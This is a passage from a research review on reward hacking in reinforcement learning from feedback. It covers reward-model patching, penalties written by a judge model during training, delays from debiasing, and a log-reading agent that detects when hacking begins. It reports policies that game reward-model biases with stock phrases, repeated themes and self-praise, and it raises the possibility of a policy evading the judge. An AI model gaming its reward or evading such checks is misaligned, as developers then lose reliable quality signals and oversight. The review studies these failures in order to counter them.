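This is the most direct test of patching described here, but the patch was fairly crude. The old reward model's scores helped select the chosen responses, so its remaining biases could carry over into the new labels. A response could be rejected for one bad habit even if it was better in other respects. There were no ties, no check by clinicians and no second round of patching. The researchers ran the test only on the clinical model, whose data are private, so others can't repeat it exactly. A better patch might have lasted longer. Still, the result shows that similar test accuracy does not indicate that a reward model is safe to optimise, even after training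 on known exploits.

### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward while the policy trains. It has three parts:

- Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing, and writes at most one new penalty.
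- A smaller language model checks every response in training against the current list of penalties.
- A penalty leaves the list when the policy has stopped triggering it.

The policy trains on the reward-model score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies. A reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets 0.4. Reward-model scoring runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

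The researchers also tried the method on story writing, with a public reward model trained on human preferences between stories. GLM 5.2 rated the stories from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Even after 200 steps, the policy trained with penalties was better than the policy trained without them had been at its best. Its quality still fell from its peak in both tasks, so the penalties slowed reward hacking but didn't stop it. Without penalties, the story policy collapsed onto one theme, and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. The habits also appeared in the policy's private reasoning, though the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning texts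 that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results, so it may have favoured replies that followed its own advice. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found a similar or larger lead at the end of training (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM's 0.45). However, about half of the lead came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies are natural and not formulaic, the quality the penalties target. The gains on clinical accuracy, ethics, assessment and rapport were smaller, between 0.19 and 0.35 points.

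Hacking also occurred when the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, even though the reward model could see earlier replies, which might have helped it detect repeated habits. Quality again fell when the policy was trained against the reward model alone and stayed high when penalties were added.

The method requires an extra judgement on every response. It also acts only after a habit has begun to spread, because the language model can detect the habit only once it appears in several responses. The word "Okay" spread just as fast with the method as without it until a penalty explicitly covered it. A habit that the language model rates as good writing would never receive a penalty, and the policy might learn to evade the judge that applies the penalties. Each run trained on a single task, and the researchers expect hacking to be harder to spot when a policy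 trains on many at once.

### The case for debiasing anyway

Debiasing can still help, because developers stop optimising a policy at some point and a smaller bias takes longer to exploit. In the stock phrase example, the share of the policy's responses that contain the phrase depends on the size of the bonus and on β, where a lower β means a weaker limit on drift.

| Bonus for the phrase | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
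|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Halving the bonus keeps the phrase out of most responses at the original β, but halving β as well brings it back to 96% of them. A partial fix therefore allows a fixed amount of extra optimisation before the phrase returns, which may be enough for many developers.

The planted-bias runs suggest that removing only some biases can still delay reward hacking, because a policy finds some exploits much later than others. On health questions, the policy began exploiting blessings at step 68 and particular words at step 91, but didn't exploit self-praise until step 460. A developer who had removed the first two biases could have trained for 400 steps before the policy exploited the third, provided that biases act independently. Each run had only one bias, so these runs can't show whether they do.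 NVIDIA's adversarial training also delayed the start of hacking. Named-bias methods are best at removing the easiest exploits, because length and formatting are both common in good answers and easy to produce.

The delay is useful only if the developer stops training in time. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking starts, without access to the clean scores. It caught all six cases, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that read each step in isolation each missed three cases. With a good enough warning, a developer could also stop a run without debiasing at its peak, so the fair measure of a debiased reward model is how much higher its own peak is. Baldo and colleagues' penalties raised the peak by 0.23 points out of 6 in counselling and by 3.2 out of 100 in stories. Most of the developers in the first table report quality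 at the end of training or for a given N, so we don't know how much their methods raise the peak.

A developer can also use both approaches. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the patched reward model with penalties added during training, and this policy again did better than one trained on the patched reward model alone.
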